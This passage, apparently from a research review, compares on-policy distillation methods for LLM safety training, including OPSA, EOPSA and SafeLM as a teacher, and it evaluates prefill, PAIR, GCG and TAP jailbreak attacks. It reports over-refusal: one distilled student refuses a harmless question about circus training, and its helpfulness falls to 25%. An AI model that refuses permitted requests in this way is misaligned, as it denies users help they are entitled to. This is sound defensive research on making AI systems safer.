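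| Training signal | Student recovers 2% of the time | Student recovers 0.01% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.020 | 0.0001 |
| Reverse KL | 0.12 | 0.0011 |
| Forward KL | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Training with reverse KL teaches recovery several times faster than training with a reward, but both gradients shrink toward zero as the student's chance of recovering approaches zero. The gradients from forward KL and from DAgger's labels do not shrink in this case.

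Researchers disagree about whether to use forward or reverse KL. *PolicyAlign* (2026) favours reverse KL, on the grounds that safety training should keep the student away from responses that break the policy and need not teach it every response the teacher might give. *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared both on reasoning models, and forward KL gave the best average safety and reasoning scores.

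In either direction, the teacher labels only prefixes that the student writes. If the student writes a harmful prefix in 1 of every 10,000 rollouts, a million rollouts would give a good teacher about 100 harmful prefixes to label. That may be enough, given what Qi and colleagues achieved with 256 examples, but a student that never writes a harmful prefix gets no labels for what to write after one.

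### A teacher made from the same model

The simplest teacher is the model itself with better instructions. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, use a frozen copy of the student whose prompt includes extra text. The text encourages refusal when the request is harmful and help when it is harmless. The student never sees this text, so it has to learn to behave as if it had. Their method, OPSA, uses an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL.

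To choose the instructions, they wrote 30 candidates and measured each one's teacher flip rate, the share of harmful requests on which the instructions turn the frozen model's unsafe answer into a safe one. They then trained each of three models with three sets of instructions, whose flip rates ranged from 9% to 78%. In every model, instructions with a higher flip rate produced a safer student.

OPSA's main comparison is with ThinkSafe, which comes close to the fair SFT baseline that earlier comparisons of SFT and RL lacked. ThinkSafe has the model write safe answers under a refusal instruction, keeps those that pass a safety classifier, and trains the same model on them with SFT. OPSA draws its prompts from the same dataset but trains on fresh samples with a label at every token. Across five models, OPSA gave a better trade-off between safety and reasoning. The gain was largest in small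 models, at 8.85 points for a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters.

The labels are much less useful late in a response. Fu and colleagues had Qwen3-0.6B answer 500 harmful requests and measured how far its predictions were from those of a safety-instructed copy. The divergence was highest over the first 10 tokens and had decayed after about 30. They see this as an advantage, because training then changes the decision to comply or refuse and leaves general reasoning alone. But most of the training signal then goes to the first few tokens, as in the shallow alignment that Qi and colleagues described.

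The divergence could be small later on because nothing is left to correct, or because the teacher, which has the same weights as the student, continues a harmful answer once it has started. The flip rate can't be used to distinguish these explanations, because Fu and colleagues measure it on answers that the teacher writes from the first word.

A teacher with safety instructions can also be too cautious. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher a written list of safety principles and distilled that teacher into Qwen3-VL-4B, which handles images and text. In one comparison with the original model, the student's safety win rate rose from 50% to 64.5%, but its helpfulness win rate fell from 50% to 25%. When asked how trainers prepare elephants for the circus, the original model described the methods and condemned them, while the student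 began by refusing.

The main cause was that the teacher's answers became shorter and more uniform once it had the principles. Reverse KL made this worse, because it heavily penalises a student for words to which the teacher assigns low probability. GRPO improved safety by about as much (63.8%) and kept helpfulness at 50.7%. On another test, however, it complied with only 51.8% of safe requests, compared with 96.6% for the distilled model.

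Wen and colleagues therefore fine-tune the teacher on a mixture of cautious and fuller answers before distillation. Their two-stage method balanced safety and helpfulness better than GRPO or ordinary on-policy distillation. But none of this directly addresses recovery. A student that learns to refuse sooner will also write fewer harmful prefixes for the teacher to label.

### How far into an answer the teacher can help

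DAgger assumes the expert knows what to do in the states where the learner ends up. Liu and colleagues tested this assumption for a teacher built from the same model as the student. The student writes the first t tokens of its response to a harmful request, and the teacher, given safety instructions, continues from there. A safety classifier then judges the complete text, and the teacher rescue rate is the share of texts judged safe.

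They report that the teacher's success rate drops steeply as the student's text gets longer. Their training method, EOPSA, uses the longest of three prefix lengths (128, 256 or 1,024 tokens) at which that rate is at least 75%. EOPSA started at 128 tokens, so the teacher must have failed on more than a quarter of the prefixes at both 256 and 1,024.

The teacher probably did much worse on prefixes that were actually harmful, because the rescue rate also counts responses in which the student was already refusing. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B answered about 54% of the harmful requests in the tests safely. If 55 of every 100 prefixes would have ended safely anyway, and the teacher finished all of these safely, a rescue rate of 75% would mean it rescued only 20 of the other 45.

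This weakens the comparison with DAgger considerably. DAgger's advantage over plain copying depends on how well the expert can limit the damage after a mistake, and it disappears if the expert also continues the scam email. The gradient toward recovery shrinks too. In the toy model with forward KL, a student that recovers 2% of the time gets a gradient of 0.88 from a teacher that refuses 90% of the time, but only 0.03 from one that refuses 5% of the time. A teacher that refuses 1% of the time would teach the student to recover less often.

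Liu and colleagues deal with this by ending each rollout at the chosen length, so the student never trains on labels beyond that point. At first this leaves out the deepest harmful prefixes, where recovery is hardest. They respond that the usable length grows during training. They measured the rescue rate every 50 steps, and at step 50 the limit rose from 128 to 1,024 tokens, where it could stay for the remaining 150 steps.

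This reply is weaker than it looks, because the teacher is frozen and can't have become better at rescuing the same text. The rate rose because the student's own text became safer, and by the end of training the rate was higher than the teacher's safety score without any student text. The longer rollouts therefore probably contain few long harmful prefixes, and the student may never train on the states that the method left out at the start. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that one length limit for all rollouts is crude when the teacher's reliability varies between responses.

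The gain from longer rollouts is also small. With a fixed limit, Qwen3-1.7B's average safety score was 84.2 at 128 tokens, 85.1 at 512 and 82.8 at 1,024, compared with 86.1 for the adaptive limit. Some of this may be noise. The full method scored 83.8 when the 75% threshold was lowered to 25%, which should lengthen rollouts early, but 89.2 with no adaptive limit.

Cutting rollouts short makes more sense in mathematics than in recovery from harmful prefixes. Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter student on only the first 1,024 tokens of its solutions, and it reached 34.8% on AIME 2024 after 30 steps. Students trained on later stretches of the same length reached 15.8% to 23.8%. A good start to a solution makes the rest easier, so the student can often finish without further help. With a prefilled harmful answer, the attacker has already chosen the start, so the later tokens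 are the ones that matter.

### Which tokens carry the correction

EOPSA's other component, a token filter, contributes more to its results. At each position, it compares the student's most likely token with the teacher's. It trains the student only where the pair suggests a safety correction, such as "Then" from the student and "But" from the teacher. On Qwen3-1.7B, this leaves about seven training tokens per response instead of several hundred. Adding the filter to full-length rollouts raised the average safety score from 83.5 to 89.2, and adding the adaptive limit as well raised it to 91.2.

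One training example shows how such a correction could teach recovery. A prompt asks the model to play a character who rejects transgender people's identities, supposedly for a story. The student's reasoning starts to plan the story, and at the 45th token the teacher prefers "But" to "Then". Near the 118th, the teacher prefers "safety" where the student would have written "user". EOPSA trains on eight of the first 128 tokens. A reward would have scored the response as a whole, without marking any of these points.

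Liu and colleagues also tested their method against PAIR, GCG and TAP, which rewrites the request much as PAIR does. They used Qwen3-4B and 100 harmful requests. GCG, the closest of the three to prefilling, again targeted the start of the reasoning. The table shows the percentage of attacks that each model resisted.

| Training | PAIR | GCG | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 79 | 74 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 97 | 55 | 100 |
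| SFT on the model's own safe answers (ThinkSafe) | 95 | 88 | 90 |
| OPSA | 98 | 63 | 96 |
| EOPSA | 100 | 83 | 100 |

EOPSA has the best average, but under GCG it is only four points better than no training, and OPSA is 16 points worse than no training. SFT on the model's own safe answers does best under GCG. With 100 requests, a gap of five points could be chance, and GCG tailors its string to each model. Still, these results are evidence against the idea that labelling the student's own text is enough to teach recovery. We would expect them if the teacher's labels mostly correct the opening.

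One way to improve the teacher is to update it as the student gets safer. In a test without the filter or the adaptive limit, replacing the teacher's weights with the student's every 100 steps raised Qwen3-1.7B's safety score from 83.5 to 91.6 but lowered its average reasoning score from 60.5 to 55.4.

### A teacher with safety built in from the start

A different model could make a better teacher. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used SafeLM-1.7B as the teacher. SafeLM's developers had built safety into its pretraining by rewriting unsafe web pages as safe text, educational articles and refusals. The student, SmolLM2-1.7B, was the same size but had ordinary pretraining.

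The researchers compared on-policy distillation with off-policy distillation, in which the student learns from text the teacher writes. All the models later received the same safety training. To test how durable the safety was, they then fine-tuned each model on GSM8K, a set of harmless school mathematics problems. The table gives the average attack success rate (%) on four sets of harmful requests.

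| Model | Before mathematics training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Student, safety training only | 2.58 | 14.16 |
| Student, off-policy distillation from SafeLM | 0.31 | 15.47 |
| Student, on-policy distillation from a teacher with ordinary safety training | 1.78 | 15.82 |
| Student, on-policy distillation from SafeLM | 0.16 | 5.16 |
| SafeLM | 0.16 | 0.80 |

Before the mathematics training, on-policy and off-policy distillation from SafeLM gave nearly equal scores, but afterwards the off-policy student was three times as unsafe as the on-policy one. On-policy distillation from a teacher with ordinary safety training did no better than safety training alone. The benefit therefore required both the student's own text and a teacher with deeper safety. The student also kept its general ability, averaging 48.2% on four tests, compared with 27.4% for SafeLM.

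DAgger's argument predicts this advantage, because the student's text contains harmful continuations for SafeLM to correct, while SafeLM's own text contains few. Shang and colleagues checked this at positions where the untrained student would write a harmful word partway through a response. On-policy distillation lowered the probability of those words almost to SafeLM's level, and off-policy distillation lowered it much less. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because one method used reverse KL and the other used forward KL.

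None of these attack success rates comes from a prefilled harmful answer, so they don't directly measure recovery. Making a harmful word less likely also does not necessarily lead to a refusal. Still, safety that survives more training may extend further into the response, since Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmful examples changes a model's first few tokens most. When harmful examples replaced 20% or more of the mathematics data, however, the on-policy student became about as unsafe as the student with ordinary safety training.

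SafeLM might also rescue answers that begin with longer harmful prefixes than a teacher that depends on instructions at the top of its prompt could. Measuring its rescue rate after harmful prefixes of increasing length would test this. If so, a developer could start the student's rollouts from those prefixes, as in RECAP, and have SafeLM label what the student writes next. The student would then not have to write a harmful prefix by chance or discover on its own how to recover from one.
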